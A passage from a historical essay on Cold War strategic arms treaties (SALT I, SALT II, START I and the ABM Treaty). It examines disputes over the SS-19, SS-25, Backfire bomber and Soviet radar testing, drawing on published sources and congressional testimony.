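Smith's sentence is consistent with every row of this table, because it refers to "dimensions" without specifying whether a builder could use the full allowance on each, and it gives the ceiling as a range, "10-15 percent". The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a study critical of the agreement, quotes Paul Nitze, a member of the American delegation, on what the negotiators had meant. He said the background made it clear that an increase of up to 15 per cent could apply to one dimension, or possibly to a combination of the two, but not to both in full. On his reading, a silo could grow by at most 32 per cent.

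A missile does not fill its silo, so an engineer who found a way to use the empty space could fit a larger missile without enlarging the silo. The usual method was a cold launch, in which gas pressure throws the missile out of the silo before its engines ignite. In a hot launch, the engines ignite inside the silo, and the exhaust needs room to escape past the missile. The defence analyst Colin Gray, quoted by the Heritage Foundation, estimated that cold launch increased a silo's usable diameter by up to 50 per cent. He thought that this, combined with the permitted growth in the silo itself, left no meaningful restraint on the size of light missiles.

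### From the SS-11 to the SS-19

The SS-19 was far more powerful than the SS-11, even though it did not use a cold launch. In the table, the volumes come from the Heritage Foundation, and the SS-19's weights come from *UR-100N / SS-19 STILLETO*, a data page from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). FAS also reports that launch weight more than doubled and throw-weight more than tripled from the SS-11 to the SS-19, which gives the upper limits shown for the SS-11's weights. The warheads and accuracies come from Soviet archive papers that Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Soviet nuclear forces, published in 2008. For the SS-11, these figures describe the later versions.

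| | SS-11 | SS-19 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Volume | 69 cubic metres | about 100 cubic metres |
| Launch weight | under 53 tonnes | 103 to 105.6 tonnes |
| Throw-weight | under 1.5 tonnes | 4.35 tonnes |
| Warheads | one, or three without separate targets | six, with separate targets |
| Radius within which half the warheads land | 960 to 1,200 metres | 650 metres |

The SS-19 had 45 per cent more volume than the SS-11, but the weights suggest a much larger increase. Together, the figures imply that the SS-11 weighed under 0.8 tonnes per cubic metre and the SS-19 more than a tonne. Either the designers packed the newer missile more tightly or one of the volume estimates is wrong. *UR-100 (SS-19)*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, gives a lower launch weight of 92.7 tonnes for the SS-19, which narrows the gap only a little. On any of these figures, a limit on volume would have constrained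 throw-weight only loosely, and a limit on silo dimensions constrained it even less.

A missile that keeps its proportions needs to be only about 13 per cent longer and wider to have 45 per cent more volume. A silo enlarged in the same way would have stayed within 15 per cent in each dimension, which would have been lawful on a generous reading of the common understanding, though not on Nitze's.

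The conversion involved much more work than those percentages suggest. Missilery.info's *UR-100N UTTH strategic missile system with 15A35 missile*, a Russian technical history that uses the Soviet name for the SS-19, says that the hot launch required demolishing almost all of each old silo. Workers removed the shaft, its head and its foundation, dug a wider hole and built a new frame of reinforced concrete, so that roughly only the centre line of the old silo remained. FAS also describes silos being dismantled and rebuilt at the same sites.

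According to FAS, the missile was 2.5 metres wide and its canister 2.9 metres wide, which left a gap of 20 centimetres on each side. Engineers used small models to study how the exhaust would behave in this gap. They fitted a light metal screen at the bottom of the canister to protect the missile from the shock of its own ignition, and the exhaust destroyed the screen as the missile rose.

The Heritage Foundation concedes that American intelligence did not find that the new silos exceeded the 10 to 15 per cent allowance. The rule restricted the dimensions of the finished silo, so the Soviet Union could rebuild one almost completely as long as the result was not much bigger. The agreement did not restrict how strong the silo could be. According to Podvig, the SS-11's old silos could withstand a blast pressure of about 2 atmospheres, and the SS-19's could withstand between 30 and 100.

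### Was the missile designed around the treaty?

The Soviet government ordered development of the SS-19 on 19 August 1970, 21 months before SALT I was signed. Missilery.info and FAS both give this date, and the archive papers also put the start of development in 1970, but CSIS puts it in 1968. The first flight test that Missilery.info lists took place on 9 April 1973, less than eleven months after the Moscow summit, so the design must have been well advanced while Kissinger and Gromyko were discussing silos.

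Rivalry between Soviet design bureaus helps to explain the missile's size. The same decree ordered a competing missile, the SS-17, to replace the SS-11. According to Missilery.info's *15P015 Strategic Missile System (MP-UR100) with 15A15 missile*, the SS-17's design bureau had to modernise the existing system as quickly and cheaply as possible. The SS-19's chief designer, Vladimir Chelomey, made his missile larger than the SS-17 but smaller than the SS-18, the successor to the heavy SS-9. He hoped it would beat the SS-17 and perhaps also replace the SS-18, because it was cheaper. The government adopted all three, which Podvig attributes largely to a wish to satisfy the design bureaus and to keep down the cost of converting silos.

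However, Missilery.info describes the 1970 decree as calling for the "heaviest" of the light missiles, which would suggest that someone was already thinking about a boundary between light and heavy missiles. This is possible, since the talks with the United States had been under way for nine months. But the site also says that treaties adopted the term later, and its English text is a machine translation, so the phrase may well be a historian's description rather than the decree's wording.

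The evidence therefore suggests that Soviet negotiators protected an existing missile from the treaty, not that engineers designed the missile to fit it. Graybeal believed this, and told the senators that the Soviets "knew full well what the size of the SS-19 was" and were not going to accept a definition that made it heavy. This is an American's inference about Soviet motives, but the dates support it, and Smirnov, given his job, almost certainly knew about the missile. The US Navy had likewise drawn up a design for a 10,000-ton cruiser more than two years before the Washington treaty set that limit. In both cases, a government entered negotiations with an existing design and agreed to a rule that allowed it.

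The treaty may still have affected details. For example, the agreed limit on silos gave the builders a reason to keep the new shafts as narrow as they could, whatever Chelomey had originally planned.

### The talks of 1975

The Interim Agreement assigned disputes to the Standing Consultative Commission, which the two governments set up in December 1972. It met in private in Geneva at least twice a year. Its mandate covered compliance questions and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous", so a government could raise a problem without alleging a violation.

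The United States raised the SS-19 at a special session it called early in 1975, almost two years after the missile's first flight test. Senator Charles Percy later asked why it had taken so long. Raymond McCrory of the Central Intelligence Agency replied that analysts could not determine the missile's volume precisely until well after the tests began. Graybeal, the American commissioner at the time, added that officials in Washington had disagreed about how to approach the issue. The first regiment went on alert soon after the session, on 26 April 1975, and 60 missiles were in place by the end of the year.

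The United States complained that the SS-19 was inconsistent with the unilateral statement, which the Soviet Union had never accepted. The commission did not resolve the complaint. Negotiators of the next agreement, SALT II, were already trying to distinguish light missiles from heavy ones, and Graybeal thought it unwise to discuss the same question in two places, because "you are likely to buy the same horse twice". The governments moved the matter to the SALT II talks, which eventually produced a definition based on weight.

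The United States could have gone further and withdrawn from the Interim Agreement by giving six months' notice and declaring that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Withdrawal would have been a drastic response to a missile the text did not clearly forbid, and it would have freed the Soviet Union to build as many silos as it liked.

### Bad faith, a misled Congress, or no violation

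Once the SS-19 was in service, critics of SALT I treated the missile as proof that the Soviet Union could not be trusted. Melvin Laird, who had been Secretary of Defense when Nixon signed the agreement, wrote in *Reader's Digest* that the Soviets had repeatedly and "contemptuously" violated their treaties with the United States. Senator John Glenn said that by moving from the SS-11 to the SS-19 they had "rubbed our noses" in the American statement. The Heritage Foundation accused the Soviet Union of evasion, but accepted that the new missiles violated the spirit of SALT I as Americans defined it and not its letter. Gray agreed that the SS-19 violated only a unilateral American understanding.

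The State Department reached the same legal conclusion in a July 1979 report, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed with its hearing. The department found that the missile's size was "not a violation" of the Interim Agreement. The two sides had never agreed on a quantitative definition that would restrain the growth of light missiles, and the Soviet delegation had openly rejected the American definition.

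This is hard to fault as a reading of the text. Article II forbids launchers for heavy missiles, and the SS-19 does not count as heavy under any agreed document. The critics could have made a better case from Brezhnev's conversation with Nixon than from the unilateral statement, because Brezhnev did say that missiles should not grow significantly. But he left the percentage open, and neither government put the promise in writing. On 25 May Kissinger told Gromyko and Smirnov that he was not insisting on volume, so a Soviet official could fairly have concluded that the Americans had dropped the point.

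The other complaint concerned what American officials had told Congress. Graybeal recalled being summoned to Capitol Hill and told that if the SS-19 was not a technical violation, it was certainly a violation of the agreement "as presented to Congress". He acknowledged that some explanations in 1972 had indicated that the unilateral statement and other measures were controlling the problem of light and heavy missiles. According to the Heritage Foundation, Kissinger cited the 10 to 15 per cent limit on silos as a specific safeguard in that year's hearings. His testimony was accurate about silos, but a senator could easily have assumed that the limit also kept missiles to about the same size.

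During the talks, a Soviet adviser told an American adviser that his country would build a missile between the SS-11 and the SS-9 in size. Graybeal stressed that this was a conversation between two advisers and not an official statement, but said it left the American delegation "clearly aware" that larger missiles were probably coming. According to him, the limit on silo dimensions was meant to keep SS-9s out of SS-11 silos, and it did, but "no one should have dreamed" that it also dealt with the SS-19.

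The complaint about Congress seems justified, but it should have been directed at the Nixon administration. Graybeal thought a presentation to Congress can help explain an agreement but cannot change what the other party has accepted. Nixon had wanted a figure so that no senator could say the Soviets were free to double the size of a missile, but the figure he got applied to the silo, and the missile inside more than doubled in weight.

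Senator Edmund Muskie asked whether unilateral statements did more harm than good, since a government might be tempted to make them to win a few votes for a treaty. Robert Buchheim, Graybeal's successor as commissioner, thought they were useful for telling the other side what the United States had in mind, as long as nobody thought they were binding. Graybeal said the statement on missile volume had clearly had no effect. He was less sure about the statement that the United States would regard the deployment of mobile ICBMs as inconsistent with the agreement's aims. The Soviet Union had tested a mobile ICBM, the SS-16, but the State Department did not believe it had deployed any.

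Senator Jacob Javits suggested a more effective kind of statement, in which a government announces what it intends to do itself. If the United States declared that it would keep sharing nuclear information with its allies, the Soviet Union would have to object or ratify the treaty knowing this. A statement about the other side's weapons doesn't force that choice, because the other side can stay silent and go ahead with its plans. Graybeal warned the senators not to mistake that silence for consent.

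### How large was the threat to Minuteman?

By the late 1970s many American analysts believed that the SS-19 and the SS-18 would soon be able to destroy most of the Minuteman force. A common estimate was that the Soviets could destroy about 90 per cent of American ICBMs with as few as 210 of their own. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, tested such claims against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry to the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee.

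American intelligence erred mainly on accuracy, which analysts measure by the radius within which half of the warheads land. In 1974 it estimated this radius at about 470 metres for the new Soviet missiles, and after 1976 at about 400 metres. The Soviet papers give 650 metres for the SS-19. For an improved version that entered service in 1979, the Americans estimated 220 to 280 metres, while Soviet planners counted on 350 to 430.

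These differences greatly change the threat to a silo. A standard formula gives the chance that a single warhead destroys its target as 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²), where C is the accuracy and R is the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo. The table assumes an R of 300 metres, a round figure for illustration. It also assumes that every warhead works and that two are aimed at each of 1,000 silos.

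| Missile and source of estimate | Accuracy | Silos destroyed by two warheads each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First SS-19, American estimate of 1974 | 470 metres | 43 per cent |
| First SS-19, Soviet papers | 650 metres | 26 per cent |
| Improved SS-19, American estimate | 250 metres | 86 per cent |
| Improved SS-19, Soviet papers | 390 metres | 56 per cent |

The third row is close to American forecasts. A 1981 intelligence estimate put the expected damage from such an attack at 75 to 80 per cent, rising to about 90 per cent by the mid-1980s. Podvig calculates, using the actual mix of Soviet missiles, that the Soviet Union barely reached the 75 to 80 per cent level in 1991.

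American analysts also seem to have overestimated the yield of the SS-19's warheads. FAS cites Western estimates of one to two megatons each, while the Soviet papers give 0.4. A warhead's power to destroy a hardened target varies roughly with the two-thirds power of its yield and the inverse square of its typical miss distance. An analyst who assumed a yield of one megaton and a miss distance of 470 metres would have credited each of the original warheads with about three and a half times its real power to destroy a silo.

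For a time the missile was even less accurate than its designers believed. They had cut short the flight tests, which ended in October 1975 after 27 launches. Later in the decade, crews fired missiles from the operational force at full range, and the warheads landed much further from their targets than predicted. According to Missilery.info, the first stage vibrated in its last seconds of firing and disturbed the instruments that measured distance, so the engines shut down at the wrong moment. Engineers eventually fixed the problem with simple dampers, which crews had to install about 20 metres down in silos that already held missiles on alert.

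Podvig's account relies heavily on one official's papers, but other evidence supports it. According to a history he cites, American intelligence revised its estimate of the SS-19's accuracy in 1985 from about 220 metres to about 390, in the middle of the range of Soviet figures. The Soviet tests also covered only 6,300 kilometres, while a real attack would cover 8,000 to 9,000, and accuracy tends to get worse with distance.

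Even given his findings, throw-weight posed a danger. By 1979 the Soviet Union had almost 500 multiple-warhead ICBMs carrying more than 3,000 warheads, a buildup the Interim Agreement had done little to prevent. A country with that much throw-weight can become more dangerous later by improving its guidance, sometimes by replacing only the top section of a missile in its silo. The Soviet Union fielded ICBMs accurate to 220 metres in 1988, so the pessimists in Washington were wrong mainly about timing, by roughly a decade. By 1988 the supposed vulnerability of Minuteman had also helped win support for two new American missiles, the MX and the Trident II.

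## How SALT II redefined light, heavy and new missiles

The Interim Agreement of 1972 barred heavy missiles from silos built for light ones, but it set no threshold for "heavy". Its successor, SALT II, defined the term. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty in Vienna on 18 June 1979, but neither country ever ratified it. According to the official American introduction to the treaty, Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate in January 1980 because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments then promised to observe the terms as long as the other did. The definitions were therefore in use for about six years, although a government that ignored them would have broken a political promise rather than a treaty in force.

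### The SS-19 as the dividing line

Under Article II, an ICBM is heavy if its launch-weight or throw-weight exceeds that of the heaviest light ICBM that either country had deployed when the treaty was signed. An understanding attached to the article, printed in *SALT II Text* (1979), identifies that missile as the SS-19, so the missile at the centre of the earlier dispute counted as light and set the upper limit for that category.

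Launch-weight is the weight of the fully loaded missile, and throw-weight under the treaty includes any decoys. Limiting both made it hard for a designer to increase throw-weight by saving weight elsewhere in the missile. An engineer who built a lighter rocket casing and used the saved weight for more warheads would stay under the launch-weight limit but could still exceed the throw-weight limit.

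The negotiators also restricted the neighbouring categories. They applied the SS-19's weights as a ceiling for missiles on submarines and aircraft, banned mobile launchers for heavy ICBMs, and allowed no ICBM heavier than the Soviet SS-18, the largest in service. Missile designers under SALT II therefore had no alternative like the one open to navies in the 1930s, which could build 10,000-ton ships with 6-inch guns when their allowance of 8-inch cruisers ran out.

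The Soviet Union kept all its SS-19s but accepted that no later light missile could be larger. The limit also allowed the United States' planned MX, a ten-warhead missile that would weigh less than the SS-19.

The definition still contained no number. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, a paper critical of the treaty, found no agreed data on the SS-19's weights and therefore rejects the Carter administration's claim of a "clear demarcation". The objection has some force, because Soviet engineers knew what the SS-19 weighed while the Americans had to estimate it, and published figures for its launch-weight still differ by up to 14 per cent. But a definition based on a weight that only one side knew exactly was still better than the word "significantly", which neither government could apply.

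### Silos and the 32 per cent rule

SALT II also settled how much a silo could grow, which the 1972 understanding had left ambiguous. Article IV limits the increase in internal volume to 32 per cent, the most that Paul Nitze's reading of the earlier rule would have allowed. Each country could divide that increase between width and depth, so a country that widened a silo by 10 per cent could deepen it by only 9 per cent.

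A common understanding in the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the treaty also limits a silo's depth and diameter individually. Neither may increase by more than the amount that would, by itself, raise the silo's volume by 32 per cent, which is 14.9 per cent for the diameter. Without this rule, a builder could have made a silo a fifth shallower and 28 per cent wider while staying within the volume limit, and so fitted a much fatter missile.

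The treaty measured a silo's growth from its dimensions on 26 May 1972, or on the day it became operational if that was later. A country therefore could not enlarge a silo by the full 32 per cent in one rebuilding and then claim another 32 per cent in the next.

### Counting by type

SALT II limited each country to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 in 1981. No more than 1,200 of these could be launchers for missiles with MIRVs, and no more than 820 of those could be for ICBMs. To check the last two limits, each government needed to know which of the other's missiles carried several warheads, but satellite images could not show what was inside a nose cone.

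The negotiators therefore counted what a type had done in tests:

- If one missile of a type had flown with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them, even if some carried a single warhead.
- If one launcher had held or fired a MIRVed missile, every launcher of that type counted as a MIRV launcher.
- No existing type could carry more warheads than it had carried in tests by 1 May 1979, which was six for the SS-19 and ten for the SS-18.

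SALT II's counting rules deliberately overcounted MIRV launchers. At the Soviet missile fields of Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, single-warhead SS-11s stood in silos that closely resembled those of nearby SS-19s, so the treaty counted every ICBM launcher at both places as a MIRV launcher. This made cheating harder, because a country could not free up room under the MIRV limit by declaring that some of its MIRVed missiles carried only one warhead.

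A country could also use a test to practise releasing more warheads than the missile carried, so the negotiators counted the manoeuvres a missile makes to aim and release warheads, whether or not it releases one. *Nuclear weapons* (Arkin, Burrows and colleagues, 1986), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes three tests between 1978 and 1983 in which the SS-18 released ten warheads and then manoeuvred as if releasing more. Some Americans concluded that it could carry 14. An official of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, replied in 1985 that nobody had tested it with more than ten and that deploying it with more would be very risky.

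The Soviet Union built almost to the limit of 820 on MIRVed ICBMs. It declared 608 launchers for them on the day of signature. Arkin and colleagues count 818 missiles at the start of 1986, about a third more, made up of 150 SS-17s, 308 SS-18s and 360 SS-19s. At the maximum tested loads, those missiles could carry 5,840 warheads.

### What made a missile new

Even with a limit on numbers, a country could replace old missiles with better ones of the same weight. The Carter administration first proposed a ban on all new types of ICBM, according to *Two Sticking Points of SALT*, a press article from the time. The Soviets refused, and the two governments agreed to allow each side one new type of light ICBM. The United States intended to use its allowance for the MX.

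This required a rule for distinguishing a new missile from an improved old one. Under SALT II, a missile is new if it differs from every ICBM tested by 1 May 1979 in the number of stages, in the type of fuel (liquid or solid) in any stage, or by more than 5 per cent in length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight. Each later version is compared with the 1979 missile. If each had been compared with the version before it, four successive increases of 5 per cent would have added up to almost 22 per cent.

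The 5 per cent limit applied to reductions as well as increases, so on a strict reading, a missile that weighed less because it carried fewer warheads than usual would be a new type. The drafters therefore exempted reductions that came only from removing warheads, decoys and the fuel needed to carry them.

The one permitted new type needed its own baseline, since engineers often change a design during testing. The first launch fixed the number of stages and the kind of fuel. The twenty-fifth launch, or the last launch before deployment if that came sooner, fixed the other four measurements. Across the last twelve of those launches, no two values of the same measurement could differ by more than 10 per cent. These rules prevented a government from testing two different missiles under one name and choosing between them later.

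The list did not include accuracy, the quantity that mattered most to the Minuteman force, so an engineer could fit a better guidance system to an SS-19 without making it a new type. A limit on accuracy would have been very hard to verify, as the American misjudgement of the SS-19 showed.

Another clause limited hidden capacity for extra warheads. On an existing type of missile with one warhead and a device to aim it, the warhead had to make up at least half of the throw-weight. Suppose a missile can throw 1,000 kilograms and its makers test it with one 300-kilogram warhead. It could carry two or three warheads of that size. The rule required a warhead of at least 500 kilograms, which left no room for a second of the same weight because the aiming device also used some of the throw-weight.

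### The SS-25

The Soviet Union soon had two new solid-fuel missiles. It declared the ten-warhead SS-24 to be its one permitted new type. It described the other, the truck-mounted, single-warhead SS-25, as a modernised SS-13, a single-warhead missile from the 1960s.

The SS-16 or the SS-20 would have been a more natural ancestor for the SS-25 than the SS-13. The State Department compared the SS-25 in size with all three, and the SS-16 and SS-20 came from the same design institute as the new missile. But the SS-20 was not an ICBM, and SALT II banned the SS-16. The SS-16 shared parts with the SS-20, and American officials feared they could not tell the two apart once they were deployed. That left the SS-13 as the only existing ICBM that the Soviets could plausibly claim to be modernising.

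The Soviet claim required the two missiles to be within 5 per cent of each other in all four measurements. The dispute centred on throw-weight. *Two Sticking Points of SALT* reports that the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency put the SS-25's throw-weight 50 per cent above the SS-13's. *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985), a White House directive signed by Ronald Reagan, concluded from "convincing evidence" gathered over nearly three years of tests that the SS-25 was a prohibited second new type. The directive added that, even if the SS-25 were not new, it would break the other rule because its warhead weighed less than half of its throw-weight.

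In October 1985 Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger confirmed that the Soviets were deploying the SS-25 and called the deployment an "unquestionable violation", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Missile Violates Ban, U.S. Charges*. The Soviet Union had already told the Standing Consultative Commission in April that it was deploying 18 SS-25s and removing 20 SS-11s. By the end of the year it had 45 SS-25s in service and had retired 70 SS-11s, so it was keeping to the limits on numbers while disputing the limit on types.

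"Unquestionable" was too strong, because SALT II had no agreed figures for the SS-13, the baseline missile. The two governments had exchanged data only on numbers of launchers and bombers. The SS-13 predated any shared definition of throw-weight, so American analysts had to estimate its throw-weight from old observations and compare it with a new estimate for the SS-25. Arkin and colleagues thought the case depended on whether the United States knew enough about both missiles.

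If the estimated difference in throw-weight is 50 per cent, the real difference still exceeds 5 per cent as long as the estimate for each missile is wrong by less than about 17 per cent. If the estimated difference is only 10 per cent, the errors must be less than about 2 per cent. The gap the Americans reported was therefore large enough to be fairly convincing, although a disagreement about which parts of the old SS-13 counted as throw-weight could have produced an error of more than 17 per cent.

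Both American charges also depended on the estimate of the SS-25's throw-weight. If analysts had overestimated it, both charges became weaker, because the gap with the SS-13 would be smaller and the warhead would make up a larger share of the throw-weight. If they had underestimated the SS-13's throw-weight, only the first charge became weaker.

### Coded test data

Much of what the Americans knew about Soviet missiles came from stations that intercepted telemetry, the radio signals that carry performance data from a missile in test flight to engineers on the ground. The Soviet Union encrypted some of this telemetry, and the SS-25 tests led to a dispute over whether it was allowed to.

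A common understanding in the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II) lets each country encrypt its telemetry except when this "impedes verification of compliance". This protected military secrets unrelated to the treaty's limits, such as details of guidance. But the country sending the signals had to judge which ones the other side needed.

The Soviet delegation offered to resolve the complaint if the Americans specified which data were missing. Arkin and colleagues report that the United States refused, because the answer would have revealed what its intelligence stations could and could not pick up. Both positions were reasonable, but together they made the rule unworkable, because the Soviets could not comply precisely without a list that the Americans could not safely provide.

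The White House called the encryption a deliberate obstacle to verification. Gertz (1985), in *Soviet test coding stymies U.S. monitoring efforts*, reported that it had kept the United States from identifying the characteristics of new and modernised missiles. This seems to conflict with the claim that the evidence against the SS-25 was convincing. Both can be true if the United States could detect a difference of 50 per cent from the remaining signals, but not one of 5 per cent. In that case, it could not have enforced the 5 per cent test against a more careful designer.

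The SS-25 is mainly a case of using an unsettled definition, since the Soviets announced the missile and argued openly that it was legal. But they also encrypted data that would have tested their argument, which brings the case closer to a concealed breach. In May 1986, Reagan cited Soviet violations and declared that the United States would no longer base its forces on the SALT limits. That November, the United States exceeded the treaty's limit of 1,320 on MIRVed missiles and bombers with cruise missiles.

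### The Backfire bomber

The negotiators never agreed on whether the Soviet Tu-22M, which Americans called the Backfire, was a heavy bomber. If it was, every Backfire would count towards the total limit of 2,250. The Soviet Union insisted that it was a medium bomber for use in Europe and at sea.

A bomber's range depends on its speed, altitude and load, whether it is refuelled in flight, and whether it has to return. *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* (Croker, 1980) describes studies by several American organisations that came to a similar conclusion. Without refuelling, a Backfire could just about cross the United States at high altitude if it flew one way and landed in a third country. The agencies disagreed on the exact range, which the DIA put at 5,000 kilometres and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) at 3,700. In the spring of 1975 the American delegation's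 working group on definitions quarrelled so bitterly that the chief negotiator, U. Alexis Johnson, told it to stop trying to define a heavy bomber.

The United States had its own reasons not to press for a strict rule based on range. Its strategic bombers depended heavily on refuelling, and it wanted to keep its tankers out of the talks. It also had aircraft based in Europe that could reach the Soviet Union. If the Backfire counted because it could reach American territory, Soviet negotiators would demand that these aircraft count too.

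Henry Kissinger proposed numerical limits instead. In January 1976 he suggested leaving out the 120 Backfires already built and counting all later ones, and then suggested a separate limit of 275 until 1982. The Soviets accepted neither. By 1977 the two governments were discussing written assurances about how the Soviet Union would use the bomber and how many it would build.

At the Vienna summit, Brezhnev read a statement that the Soviet Union would not give the Backfire the ability to strike the United States, including by refuelling it in flight, and would not raise production above the "present rate". Carter asked him to confirm that the rate was 30 a year. According to Croker, Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko refused to answer, and the argument continued the next day until Brezhnev confirmed the figure and complained of "another Soviet concession!" Carter replied that the United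 States considered these commitments essential to the treaty.

This was a government's promise about its own weapons, unlike the 1972 American statement on missile volume, but the two sides soon disagreed about its scope. In August 1979 the White House told the Senate that any significant improvement in range or payload would be inconsistent with the promise. The Soviets answered that American interpretations did not bind them.

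The promise about Backfire numbers was easier to judge than the one about use. Arkin and colleagues put production at slightly below 30 a year in 1984 and 1985. The White House complained that the Soviet air force had temporarily sent Backfires to Arctic bases in three successive years, and considered this inconsistent with the promise not to let them reach the United States. Soviet naval Backfires had used the same bases since 1975. The Arctic deployments put the bombers closer to the United States but did not prove that the Soviets intended to attack it.

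In 1985 the DIA lowered its estimate of the Backfire's range substantially, towards the CIA's. If the lower figure was right, the definition that the American delegation had fought over ten years earlier rested partly on a mistake. But by 1985 the Soviet Union also had about 276 Backfires that did not count towards the treaty's limit, equal to 12 per cent of the total it allowed.

### What START I changed

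The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, on 31 July 1991, and it was in force from December 1994 to December 2009. It defined a heavy ICBM as one with a launch-weight above 106,000 kilograms or a throw-weight above 4,350 kilograms. These are essentially the SS-19's figures, so the threshold had hardly changed since 1979, but the treaty text now stated it in numbers.

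START I made the test for a new type looser in most respects:

| Feature | Change that made a type new under SALT II | Change that made a type new under START I |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stages or kind of fuel | any | any |
| Length | more than 5 per cent | 10 per cent or more, with or without a change in the rest of the missile if the first stage changed that much |
| Diameter | more than 5 per cent | 5 per cent or more in the first stage |
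| Launch-weight | more than 5 per cent | 10 per cent or more |
| Throw-weight | more than 5 per cent | an increase of 21 per cent or more, together with a change of 5 per cent or more in the first stage's length |

The wider margins mattered less because START I generally allowed new types. It limited warheads and total throw-weight instead, so a country gained less by passing off a new missile as an old one.

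The main improvement was in the baseline. The two governments exchanged the length, diameter, launch-weight and throw-weight of each type of missile and updated the data every six months. They displayed missiles so that inspectors could check the declared dimensions, and a protocol set out how to determine throw-weight. With limited exceptions, they also stopped encrypting telemetry and gave each other recordings of it after each test, so neither had to reveal which signals it had failed to intercept.

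The Soviet declarations eventually provided evidence on the SS-25 dispute, listing the missile's throw-weight as 1,000 kilograms, 67 per cent more than the SS-13's 600. This supports the American view but does not settle the legal question completely, because the rules for measuring throw-weight had changed since 1979. The Backfire stayed outside the main limits, and the Soviet Union again made a separate promise about it. The earlier promise had limited the rate of production, while the new one capped the number in service at 300 for the air force and 200 for the navy.

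Disputes about the basic facts of existing missiles mattered much less, but disputes about compliance continued. American and Russian inspectors carried out more than a thousand inspections, and some of the new complaints were about the inspections themselves, for example that covers hid too much of a missile's front section. When the treaty expired, the US government judged that Russia had kept to the central limits but that several long-running questions remained open.

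The argument over new types returned under START, with the incentives reversed. START did not let a country add warheads to an existing type beyond the number it had declared. The RS-24, which Russia tested with several warheads, closely resembled the single-warhead Topol-M, so Russia had reason to call it a new type, whereas the Soviet Union had needed the SS-25 to count as an existing one. Russia put the RS-24 into service only after START had expired.

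## Exact numbers or general wording: the ABM Treaty

SALT I left the word "heavy" undefined, and START I eventually replaced it with figures in kilograms. Exact numbers have a drawback, however, because they make it easier to design weapons to the limit. A general phrase can also cover weapons that nobody had thought of when the parties signed, though the parties are more likely to argue about what it means.

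The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty used both exact numbers and general wording. Nixon and Brezhnev signed it together with the Interim Agreement in May 1972. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000) explains that the two were linked because many officials believed neither country would limit its missiles if the other could shoot them down. The treaty forbade either side to defend its whole country, but allowed each two small sites, cut to one in 1974, with at most 100 interceptor missiles per site.

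### "Tested in an ABM mode"

The treaty did not limit defences against aircraft, but these have the same main parts as missile defences: radars, launchers and interceptors. A country with thousands of anti-aircraft missiles might gradually improve them until they could stop nuclear warheads. Article VI therefore forbade the parties from giving such equipment the ability to counter strategic ballistic missiles, and from testing it "in an ABM mode".

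The treaty never defines "tested in an ABM mode", although the phrase helps determine which radars it restricts. In the text reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, ABM radars include any radar "of a type tested in an ABM mode". A single forbidden test could therefore make every radar of that type an ABM radar, which the parties could keep only at the permitted sites and test ranges.

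On 7 April 1972, the American delegation stated what it would count as testing a radar "in an ABM mode," according to the United States and Soviet Union's *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). One example was a radar that took measurements of a target flying a strategic missile's path as the target re-entered the atmosphere. The delegation exempted radars used for range safety or for instrumentation, which means recording what happens in a test.

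### The SA-5 radar

In 1973 and 1974, the United States observed that a radar from the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile system, seemed to be tracking strategic missiles during test flights. According to the State Department report that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed in 1979, the radar may have tracked the missiles during re-entry into an ABM test range, which closely matched the American example.

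The Soviets could have been using the radar only to record the tests, to collect data for a new missile defence, or to start turning the SA-5 into one. The State Department called the activity ambiguous and noted that an upgrade would have required much more testing, of a different kind, and visible changes to other parts of the system, which never appeared.

When the United States raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission, the Soviets replied that they had not tested any air-defence radar in an ABM mode, and that the treaty did not limit the use of other radars for range safety or instrumentation. The Americans had written that exemption into their own statement, which Sidney Graybeal, the American commissioner at the time, later said "may have hurt us". The tracking stopped shortly after the exchange.

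This is probably the best evidence for general wording. The United States had no agreed definition and could not prove a violation, yet it got the result it wanted. The timing does not show that the Soviets stopped because of the complaint, since they may already have had the data they needed. They also gave up little by stopping, whereas satisfying the American complaint about the SS-19 would have meant giving up a new missile.

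### Filling in the phrase

The two governments later made the wording more specific. The Standing Consultative Commission's *Agreed Statement* (1978) lists what makes a radar "tested in an ABM mode", such as tracking a strategic missile and guiding an ABM interceptor towards it. It exempts radars built and used only as instruments, but bars the parties from measuring strategic missiles with air-defence radars used as instruments at ABM test ranges. This removed the Soviet justification in the SA-5 case by forbidding a specific activity, without setting a numerical limit.

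The 1978 statement also settled where the test ranges were. In 1972 the Americans had listed the ranges they knew of, and the Soviets had answered that the treaty's wording was clear enough. In October 1975 the Soviet Union installed an ABM radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula, which was not on the American list. The statement names two ranges for each country, and Kamchatka is one of the Soviet ranges.

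According to the Congressional Research Service, the text of the statement was still classified in 2000, so critics had to argue about violations without the agreed definition. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* alleged that the Soviets had repeatedly tested anti-aircraft missiles in an ABM mode at altitudes above 100,000 feet (about 30 kilometres). In 1972 John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, had told the Senate that tests of non-ABM defences should stay below 40 kilometres and use targets no faster than 2 kilometres per second. The Pentagon used these figures, known as the "Foster Box", to decide which of its own tests needed a legal review. An altitude slightly above 30 kilometres would not have triggered a review, so the altitude in the allegation proves little by itself.

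### The radar limit of three million

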